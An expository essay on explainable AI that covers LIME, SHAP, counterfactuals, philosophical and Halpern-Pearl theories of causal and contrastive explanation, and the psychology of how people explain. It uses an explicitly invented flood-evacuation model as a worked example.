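# Explanation in AI as a social-science question, and what disaster managers' explanations add

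## What explainable AI is and what is in dispute

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods meant to let people understand why an AI system took an action or gave an output, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or a flood warning. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, the computer scientist Miller (2017) calls the person or system that gives an explanation the explainer and the person who receives it the explainee.

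*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "explainable AI" to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, but MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. Researchers still often use "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies.

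There is a large literature on how people explain their decisions to one another. Much of the argument within XAI is about what the field should take from that literature and from studies of professionals who have to explain their decisions. These professionals include disaster managers, the officials and commanders who plan for, direct or coordinate the response to disasters. They may have to explain, for example, why they are ordering people to leave their homes.

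### How a model can be accurate and opaque

A programmer who writes rules by hand can point to the rule behind an output. In machine learning, a training program instead adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it combines its inputs, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Buijsman (2023) points out in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that some models have up to a trillion parameters, and that their calculations are too numerous to follow and also have no easily understood meaning. The designers can read every number in the model and still not know why it found a cat in a particular picture. In *Explainable artificial intelligence*, a chapter for general readers, Miller says that human working memory can handle only five to seven variables.

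Developers accept this complexity for the sake of accuracy. On large datasets, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, according to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

Accuracy measures only how often a model is right, and a model can be right for reasons that don't hold on new data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It got 94% right on messages held back from training, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages from elsewhere, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier scored 57.3%. A second version,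 trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading features, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the new pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on new pages.

### Who wants the explanation

Developers want explanations to catch faults of that kind. Users want to know whether to act on an output. A doctor who can see that a flu prediction rests on sneezing and headache, for example, can check it against medical knowledge. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three aims for people affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. Regulators and auditors want evidence that the system complies with the law. These needs conflict, as Martens and colleagues observe,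 because detail that helps a developer can overwhelm a customer, and a version simple enough for the customer may not satisfy the regulator.

Courts and lawmakers have begun to give people a right to explanations of automated decisions that affect them. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, the customer has a right to learn which personal data were used in the decision and how, and giving them the algorithm is not enough. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy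 Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that an amendment has since moved the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Blakes (2026) reports that people in Quebec can ask for the reasons and principal factors behind a fully automated decision.

A person can have a right to an explanation that no one is able to supply. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that owes the explanation often lacks the evidence to reconstruct the decision. This can easily happen when, as in the Austrian case, one firm refuses the contract and another computes the score.

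### An invented example: the Eastside flood model

Suppose a model scores a district's flood risk from two inputs, the river level and the state of the levee (the embankment that holds the river back). It recommends evacuation at a score of 60 or more.

| River | Levee | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sound | 20 | Stay |
| High | Sound | 40 | Stay |
| Low | Damaged | 30 | Stay |
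| High | Damaged | 80 | Evacuate |

The district of Eastside has a high river and a damaged levee. Its score is 80, and the model recommends evacuation. This example is invented, and the model is so small that the table contains all of its behaviour. No special method is needed to explain it, which makes it useful for showing what the methods do.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. For images, the result is often a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels are those that matter most to the output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute one by measuring how much a very slight change in each pixel would shift the score for a class such as "dog". This is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel, and a single backward pass through the network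 computes it for every pixel.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single output of a model without access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of a photograph, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation consists of the formula's terms, perhaps six or ten words with a weight for each. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *L* is the mismatch between *g* and the original model *f* on the copies, weighted by their closeness *π*, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The formula only needs to hold near the original input.

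To test whether this helps people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted it after seeing ten of its predictions. After they also saw which parts of each picture LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students saw only a bad model, so the explanations may have made them more suspicious in general. Another of the team's experiments is evidence against this, because crowd workers who compared explanations from the two Christianity-and-atheism classifiers were good at picking the better one.

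SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for sharing out what a group of players has earned together. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the earnings are the gap between the model's output and a baseline. The method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each addition moves the score, and averages over every possible order. For input *i* out of a set *F*, with *S* standing for the inputs already added, the formula is

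$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

For Eastside, take the calm state as the baseline, with its score of 20. If the river rises first, it adds 20 points (from 20 to 40). If the levee has already failed, the same rise adds 50 (from 30 to 80). The levee works the same way, adding 10 points if it goes first and 40 if it goes second. With two inputs there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

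- River: ½[(40−20) + (80−30)] = 35
- Levee: ½[(30−20) + (80−40)] = 25

The two values sum to 60, the gap between 80 and 20. Alone, the river adds 20 points and the levee adds 10. The other 30 points appear only when both go wrong together. The Shapley rule splits those 30 evenly, so the river gets 35 and the levee gets 25.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this one has all three of the following properties. The contributions add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent input gets zero (missingness), and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters as much or more (consistency). LIME can violate local accuracy or consistency. For example, an unweighted linear fit to the four flood scores also gives 35 for the river and 25 for the levee, but it starts from 12.5, so its total for Eastside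 is 72.5 instead of 80.

Calculating Shapley values exactly means considering every combination of inputs, and because two inputs make four combinations and thirty make more than a billion, programs in practice estimate the values. SHAP normally uses the model's average prediction as its baseline, and a different baseline gives different numbers. The method remains popular despite these limitations, and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) calls Shapley values a convincing candidate for the task.

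### Examples and counterfactuals

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists exemplars and counterfactuals among the alternatives to attribution. An example-based explanation shows cases similar to the one in question. For Eastside, it might be a list of districts that previously had a high river and a damaged levee, and what happened to them. The explainee has to work out what the cases have in common.

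A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a refused loan, where an applicant who earned £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Eastside has two counterfactuals. It would have scored 40 with a sound levee or 30 with a low river, and the model would not have recommended evacuation in either case. Repairing the levee would therefore have been enough, even though the river has the larger Shapley value. Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that alters the result, but they add that several different counterfactuals may be more useful, depending partly on what the person can change; nobody in Eastside, for example, can lower the river.

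The Court of Justice came close to recommending this form in the Austrian case, when it suggested telling people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

### Two distinctions

Justifying a decision means giving reasons why it was right, which is separate from explaining how it came about. "The river was high and the levee damaged, so the score passed 60" explains the Eastside recommendation but does not justify it. A resident may reasonably ask why the threshold is 60 and not 85, or whether the danger of staying outweighs the danger of moving a hospital at night, and Shapley values don't help with either question. If the levee sensor was faulty, the evacuation may have been a mistake even though the explanation of the score is still correct. Martens and colleagues find the same difference in lending between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why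 am I not credit-worthy".

The other distinction is between faithfulness, how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility, how convincing it seems to people. Suppose an official tells Eastside residents that the model reacted to heavy rain. They would probably believe it, but rainfall is not one of the model's inputs. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that also separates faithfulness from giving correct arguments for the answer. Heavy rain might be a good reason to evacuate even if it played no part in the score.

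*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation's plausibility does not depend on the model being right. This makes it risky to judge explanations by their effect on people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who, when weighing a prediction of reoffending, mistakes a convincing but false explanation for the model's real reasoning.

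### The dispute

Some philosophers, several of whom Buijsman reviews, doubt that explanation is necessary at all. London argues that people should decide which AI systems to trust by their tested performance, and compares AI to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Robbins argues that anyone able to tell good reasons from bad ones in an explanation could write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman seems right to answer that people can recognise a cat, or a bad reason for calling something a cat, without being able to write down the rule. London's argument is harder to answer. Buijsman replies that a doctor can still say why she chose aspirin, but her reason may simply be that it has worked before, and an AI system can have a track record too. The better reply is that a good record may not hold when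 conditions change, as happened with the classifier with 94% accuracy when the material changed.

Those who do want explanations disagree about what should come first. Miller would model them on the explanations people give one another. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to establish that an explanation accurately represents the model, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Martens and colleagues think what makes an explanation good depends on who is asking, for what purpose and in what setting. Others want AI systems to help people weigh their options instead of explaining a recommendation.

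## Contrastive and causal theories of explanation

Miller's case for modelling AI explanations on human ones relies on the philosophical claim that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. Philosophers came to this idea after finding counterexamples to simpler accounts of explanation, and they still disagree about how widely it applies.

### Explanation as deduction

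In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they required that a description of the event follow logically from the explanation, that everything in the explanation be true, and that the deduction depend on at least one law. For example, an astronomer can deduce where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws and the present positions, velocities and masses of Mars and the Sun. Hempel thought such a deduction gives understanding because it shows people had reason to expect the event.

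This account accepts too much as an explanation when applied to AI models. If a model's fixed rule can stand in for a law of nature, then "the river is high, the levee is damaged, and the table gives 80 for that combination" explains the Eastside score. But a neural network's output also follows from its parameters and input, so a printout of the whole calculation would count as an explanation even though nobody could understand it.

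Philosophers objected that some deductions meet all the conditions but explain nothing. From the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, we can deduce the length of the pole's shadow, and these facts also explain it. We can just as well deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A deduction can also meet the conditions while relying on an irrelevant fact. In an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows that he won't, but the pills aren't the reason.

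The obvious diagnosis is that shadows don't cause flagpoles and the pills don't cause the man's failure to become pregnant. Hempel didn't want to base explanation on causes because he thought causation needed analysis too. He took a causal claim such as "my knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell" to refer tacitly to a law connecting knocks with spills. The flagpole case is awkward for this reply because the same laws connect pole and shadow in both directions.

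### Causes and foils

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. This deals with the flagpole case, but causal histories are long. The history of the Eastside recommendation includes the rain upstream, the people who built the levee and the council that bought the software. Lewis's account doesn't by itself show which of these a resident needs to hear about. Lipton gives a simpler example in *Making a Difference*. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it.

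Bas van Fraassen had already argued in 1980 that the choice depends on the question. He treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as having a contrast class, a set of alternatives to what happened. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "why this one and not that one?" or "why now, when it was straight before?", and each needs a different answer. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the questioner has in mind the foil. A contrastive explanation cites what makes the difference between the fact and the foil. A causal explanation cites causes of the event, whether or not it names a foil.

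Van Fraassen went further and let context also decide what kind of information counts as relevant. He told a story about a tower whose owner chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and he concluded that a shadow can sometimes explain a height. Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the owner's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They also pointed out that if any relation can count as relevant, so can "astral influence", and then any truth can explain any other. Their reply seems right, because the questioner's choice of foil doesn't change what caused what.

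Lewis also proposed that the answer to a contrastive question should describe how the actual causal history differs from the one the alternative would have had. Lipton thought this too loose. In the flood model, the high river at Eastside is part of the history of Eastside's evacuation, but it would not be part of the history of an evacuation of Westside, which has its own stretch of river. Under Lewis's proposal, it therefore counts as a difference between the two histories even if the river is high in both places. Lipton's stricter rule, the difference condition, requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Miller (2018) adopts this condition in a paper on the mathematics of contrastive explanation.

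Take two questions about the Eastside recommendation, with the threshold for evacuation at 60.

| Case | River | Levee | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside today | High | Damaged | 80 | Evacuate |
| Westside today | High | Sound | 40 | Stay |
| Eastside yesterday | Low | Damaged | 30 | Stay |

If someone asks why evacuate Eastside and not Westside, the answer is the damaged levee, because the river is high in both districts. If they ask why today and not yesterday, the answer is the high river, because the levee was already damaged yesterday.

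The Shapley values for Eastside are 35 for the river and 25 for the levee whichever question the resident asks, because the calculation doesn't use the foil. For the question about Westside, they wrongly rank the river first. The problem is the calm-state baseline, not the Shapley formula. With Westside as the baseline, the levee gets 40 and the river 0. With yesterday as the baseline, the river gets 50 and the levee 0.

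James Woodward's 2003 theory gives a clearer test of what counts as a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it connects explanation with information that is useful for manipulation and control. A good explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone intervened on one factor and left the others alone. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. Woodward also accepts explanations based on generalisations with exceptions, such as Mendel's law of segregation, so he doesn't require every explanation to rest on a law of nature.

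### Causes as equations

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl worked out a mathematical definition of causes along these lines. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation with variables and structural equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Background conditions outside the equations fix the starting values. For Eastside, they make the river high and the levee damaged, and two equations do the rest:

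- Score = the table's entry for River and Levee
- Evacuate = yes if Score ≥ 60, otherwise no

The equals sign works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, so changing River changes Score, but not the other way round. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value. The formula [River ← low](Evacuate = no) means that if someone set the river to low, the model would not recommend evacuation.

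The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. At a threshold of 60, both factors pass the test, because either a low river or a sound levee would have kept the score below 60.

The test breaks down when a second cause stands ready to do the same job. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw the bottle would have shattered anyway, from Billy's rock, yet her throw plainly broke it. Halpern and Pearl responded with a more elaborate test, which they revised once and which Halpern later revised again. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version. *X* = *x*, where *X* may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an event *φ* if it meets three conditions:

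- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and *φ* both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables *W*, possibly empty, and some other value *x′* of *X*, such that setting *X* to *x′* while holding *W* at its actual values *w* would have prevented *φ*. In symbols, [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*]¬*φ*.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the other two conditions.

AC3 excludes irrelevant details from a cause, such as the sneeze in "he dropped a match and sneezed" as the cause of a fire. In the rock-throwing example, AC2 lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. No fact that we could hold fixed makes Billy's throw matter in the same way.

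### When either factor would have been enough

Now suppose the authorities lower the threshold to 25. A high river alone scores 40 and a damaged levee alone scores 30, so either is enough for the model to recommend evacuation. Eastside has both, so if only one had been absent, the model would still have recommended evacuation. By the but-for test, then, neither factor caused the recommendation.

Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down the forest. Whether each counts as a cause depends on the version of the definition. The version in *Causes and Explanations*, like the one before it, lets us test a suspected cause by assuming things that did not happen, provided the suspected cause still produces the effect under that assumption. If we assume that the levee is sound, the high river still produces an evacuation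 (40), and a low one would not have (20). The river is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the levee.

The 2015 version allows only actual facts to be held fixed. The levee is damaged, so evacuation would follow even if the river were low. The high river alone is therefore not a cause, and neither is the damaged levee alone. The score falls to 20 only if both change, so the cause is the high river and the damaged levee together, and each factor is part of it.

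The earlier verdict is closer to how people talk, which Halpern concedes is arguably a point in its favour, but the 2015 verdict is more useful to a resident. At a threshold of 60, each factor is a cause by itself, and changing either would have been enough to avoid the recommendation. At 25, both would have had to change. The earlier versions don't show this difference because they count each factor as a cause at both thresholds.

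The earlier versions also count too many things as causes. In another of Halpern's cases, an assassin decides against poisoning a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote. Under the earlier versions, the antidote caused the victim to survive, because it would have saved the victim if there had been poison. Most people disagree. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

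None of the versions gets every case right. If the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, all three make the antidote a cause of survival, which again seems wrong. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and he added a theory of what is normal. The flood equations also leave out what is normal. If the river is high every spring and the levee has never been damaged before, most people would blame the levee. Halpern (2015) writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful.

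### Adding the foil

Miller builds the foil into this framework, using the 2015 definition of cause. In Miller's definition, a contrastive cause is a pair of values of the same variable. One value is at least part of a cause of the fact, and the other is at least part of a cause of the foil. The two values must differ, as Lipton's condition requires. Miller gives separate definitions for a foil that never happened ("why evacuate Eastside instead of leaving people there?") and for a comparison between two things that both happened, in different places or at different times. The question about Westside is a comparison because the model did advise Westside to stay, and the question about yesterday is also a comparison.

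At a threshold of 60, the high river and the damaged levee are each a cause of the recommendation for Eastside. The recommendation for Westside has only one cause, the sound levee, because damage to it would have raised the score to 80, while a lower river would not have changed the recommendation. The levee is the only variable that is a cause of both recommendations, so the contrastive cause is the pair (damaged, sound). Yesterday's recommendation also had a single cause, the low river, so the pair for the question about yesterday is (high, low).

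A foil doesn't always narrow the explanation. If the foil is a district with a low river and a sound levee, Eastside differs from it in both respects, and the answer should include both. At a threshold of 25, Westside also has to evacuate, so "why not Westside?" is based on a mistake that the answer should correct.

In Halpern and Pearl's framework, an explanation also has to tell the explainee something new. They represent the explainee's knowledge as the set of situations he or she considers possible, and an explanation has to rule some of these out. A resident who can see the river from her window learns nothing from hearing that it is high. Miller took this requirement from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, and McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, show that he also inherited that definition's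 faults.

One fault of the original definition appears in the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. The definition requires a fire in every situation the explainee considers possible, so it yields no explanation if the explainee considers every combination of lightning and match possible, including neither. Flood residents would also get no explanation at a threshold of 25 if they knew nothing about the river or the levee. Halpern's later definition gives the sensible result that the lightning and the match each explain the fire.

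Halpern's later definition also has a problem. In a variant of the fire example, the match can start the fire only if someone has also spilled benzine, and the explainee knows that nobody dropped a match unless there was benzine. Halpern's definition accepts the match alone as an explanation because the explainee can infer the benzine. The philosopher Borner objects that real people don't draw every conclusion they could, and offers a definition that requires the explanation to mention the benzine. McAreavey and Liu rework Miller's definition using both Halpern's and Borner's. Borner's seems safer for explanations to the public, since residents under an evacuation order are unlikely to work out the missing steps.

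### Does every why-question have a foil?

In his survey, Miller claims, without allowing for exceptions, that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not just why P happened. Lewis was more cautious and distinguished plain why-questions from contrastive ones. People investigating a flood, for instance, may want its whole causal history without having a particular alternative in mind.

A defender of Miller can always supply a foil by adding "rather than not", so that "Why did you evacuate Eastside?" becomes "Why did you evacuate Eastside rather than not evacuate it?" But this foil adds very little, because at a threshold of 60 the answer to both questions is the river and the levee.

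There is also reason to doubt that the plain question and its "rather than not" version always have the same answer. Suppose forecasters gave Eastside a 10% chance of flooding, and it flooded. Hempel thought a hypothesis that makes an event less likely than not can't explain it, while Salmon and Richard Jeffrey thought it could. Sober argues that a hypothesis can't explain why one thing happened rather than another unless it makes the first more probable than the second. If Salmon and Jeffrey are right as well, the forecasters' hypothesis can explain why Eastside flooded, but not why it flooded rather than staying dry. The two questions would then have different answers, and some why-questions would have no foil. Miller's claim is better read as a psychological claim about what people usually want.

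Philosophers have also disputed whether contrastive questions are a separate kind of question. Gijsbers (2018) describes the issue as whether the thing to explain is a single item or a contrast between it and a set of incompatible alternatives. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?", which would make it an ordinary question about two facts. Lipton denied that the two are equivalent. If "why did the model recommend evacuation for Eastside and not for Westside?" is a question about two facts, a full answer has to include Eastside's river, because the score there would have been only 30 without it. Answering the contrastive question requires citing only the levee, which is also why contrastive explanations are usually easier to give.

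Temple was still right that contrastive explanation involves no special sort of causation. Miller's contrastive causes consist entirely of ordinary causes of the fact and of the foil, and McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition and both of their own fit a single scheme that works with any definition of non-contrastive explanation. The foil determines which of the existing causes belong in the explanation. An AI system that gets the causes wrong will therefore get the contrastive answer wrong too, even if it has understood the question.

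### Causes in the world and causes inside a model

In one respect, these theories suit AI models better than floods. A model's exact equations are recorded, and anyone with access can change an input and run the model again, whereas nobody knows the exact equations that govern a river.

Someone still has to choose the variables. Halpern and Pearl stress that an event can be a cause only relative to a particular set of equations, and that whatever those equations leave in the background can't be a cause. They consider this an advantage because it focuses debate on which description of the situation is better. In the flood equations, the threshold of 60 is part of the background. If it were a variable, it would pass the but-for test, since Eastside would not have to evacuate at a threshold of 85. By leaving the threshold out, an agency rules out its own policy as a cause.

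The choice is much harder for a neural network that works on pixels. Buijsman accepts that heatmaps and counterfactuals correctly describe part of a model's behaviour, but a heatmap doesn't show why the highlighted area matters. People who see a highlighted shovel assume the model has responded to a shovel, when it may have responded to a colour, a shape or a more complex mixture. Their account of the model then includes a variable, "shovel", that the model itself may not use.

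Two programs can also give the same output for every input and still differ in what causes that output. Suppose the threshold is 25 and a programmer replaces the score with three separate alarms: one for a high river only, one for a damaged levee only, and one for both together. The recommendations stay the same. But in Eastside the two single-factor alarms are silent, and the 2015 definition lets us hold them silent. A low river would then have meant no evacuation, so the river is now a cause by itself, and so is the levee. Halpern, who makes the same change to the forest fire example, thinks this result is correct because the new variables describe how the effect came about. An XAI method that only feeds in inputs and records outputs therefore can't always identify the actual causes of an output.

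The causes of an output can also differ from the causes of the thing it describes. A model that estimates the heights of flagpoles from photographs of their shadows makes the deduction that is awkward for Hempel and Oppenheim's account, inferring height from shadow. The shadow causes the estimate but not the height.

The reverse can happen when inputs affect each other outside the model. Suppose the high river damaged Eastside's levee, and the threshold is 25. Inside the model, where each input can vary alone, neither factor passes the but-for test. In the world, a low river would have left the levee sound, the score would have been 20, and nobody would have had to leave, so the river passes the test. An engineer checking the software needs the answer for the model, but a resident asking why she had to leave her home is more likely to want the one about the river.

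## The case for modelling AI explanations on human ones

Miller's survey first circulated in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. It draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that people will expect machines to explain things the way people do, which researchers have studied for decades. XAI researchers have mostly ignored that work and relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller thinks those intuitions are a poor guide, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't understand it at all. He calls this "the inmates running the asylum", after a book by Alan Cooper about programmers who design software for themselves instead of their users.

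### What XAI papers cite and test

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, checked the charge of neglect on a small scale. They took the 23 papers on a reading list that members of the field had compiled for a 2017 workshop on XAI. They excluded a survey of the psychology of explanation and five papers they judged off topic. They then asked whether each of the remaining 17 cited experimental research on how people explain things, and whether its evaluation used data from human behaviour.

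Eleven of the 17 papers cited no such research, four cited some, and one had a reference that couldn't be traced. Only one, itself a survey paper, was scored as building on the research. Of the 14 papers that had something to test, four used human data. In the paper-by-paper scores, none of the four that used human data cited the psychology of explanation.

Miller and colleagues praise the developers of LIME, one of the four, for working out through their own experiments how people judge explanations. This suggests that a team can do good work without the social science. But many researchers can't run a series of experiments, and Miller and colleagues argue that the existing literature is a sensible place for them to start.

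Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) carried out a later and much larger review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user interview" and "end-user evaluation", which left 253 to read. Of these, 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh had expected 30% or 40%. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the count as 126 rather than 128.)

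The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers, and their search terms don't include "user study", a very common name for this kind of test. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences reported an evaluation with users. One in five is probably closer to the true share, and it still leaves most methods untested on the people they are for. Some of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the explanation was explainable, and 13 papers didn't report how many people took part. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls a similar imbalance at the top conferences in 2023, with far more papers on new methods than on their practical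 impact.

So the charge of neglect is justified, but whether the neglected research would improve AI explanations depends on what it found.

### Reasons and mere causes

The classic evidence that people treat machines like people comes from a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. When asked what they saw, the volunteers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller infers, following de Graaf and Malle, that people will want an AI system's behaviour explained in the terms they use for human behaviour.

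The psychologist Bertram Malle has described in detail how people explain behaviour. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as falling over, by its causes, and intentional behaviour, such as choosing a book, mostly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. They also explain intentional acts by what shaped those reasons, such as personality or culture, and by what made the act possible.

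Suppose a commander evacuates Eastside because she believes the levee will fail and wants everyone out first. Her caution after an earlier flood contributed to that reason, and the buses she had available made the evacuation possible. These facts explain how the evacuation came about, but they don't justify it, because her belief about the levee may have been careless.

Malle also found that small changes in wording affect what an explanation implies. "She left because the levee is failing" suggests that the speaker agrees with her, while "because she thinks the levee is failing" leaves that open. The designers of an AI system face the same choice of wording. If a faulty sensor reports damage to a sound levee, "because the sensor reported damage" is a true explanation, but "because the levee is damaged" is not.

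Malle's scheme fits some software well. Programs that plan a robot's route have explicit goals, and some AI systems represent beliefs, desires and intentions. The Eastside model has none of these, so telling a resident that it "wanted to keep her safe" would be telling her something false. Responses to the 1944 film show how readily people talk about moving objects in this way, but not that such talk helps them understand a machine.

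### Contrast

The first of Miller's four findings is that explanations are contrastive. Lipton and others made the philosophical case for this, and experiments also support it. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe a set of robots and others to explain why each robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained focused on the features that separated one category from another. In several studies, Lim and Dey found that users of software that adapts to its surroundings often asked "Why not ...?"

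People often leave the foil unstated, which makes it difficult for an AI system to answer them. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Miller suggests that when the user names no foil, the system can assume the normal case. For example, it would compare a patient diagnosed with glaucoma to typical people who don't have it. This is reasonable, though someone has to decide who counts as typical.

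Some evidence goes against short contrastive answers. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast* reports that even when a situation invites a contrast, people prefer an explanation that combines enough factors to produce the effect over one that cites only the factor that differs. People who ask "why Eastside and not Westside?" would then prefer "the river is high and the levee is damaged" to "the levee is damaged". The shorter answer correctly identifies the difference but omits the high river, which makes the damaged levee dangerous.

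### Which causes people pick

Miller's second finding is that people explain an event by selecting a few of its causes. The philosopher N. R. Hanson imagined a fatal road accident in which a doctor attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right. By the psychologist Denis Hilton's count, a crash story of a few paragraphs can involve more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people asked to explain the crash mention very few.

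In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about Mr Jones, who drove through a yellow light and died when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hit him. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left work early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change whatever was abnormal, which was the route in the first version and the departure time in the second. But when Kahneman and Tversky asked them to imagine belonging to the teenager's family instead, the participants more often changed something the teenager had done.

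Abnormality also makes "faulty seals" a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion than "oxygen in the atmosphere". Both were necessary for the explosion, but oxygen is present at every launch.

People are also more inclined to wish away events that someone could control. Girotto and colleagues told participants about Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she dies. A stop at a bar, unusual traffic and other accidents had delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly wished away the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. They were less inclined to wish away a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him. In a similar study by McCloy and Byrne, people were more likely to name an event as a cause if they thought it was inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

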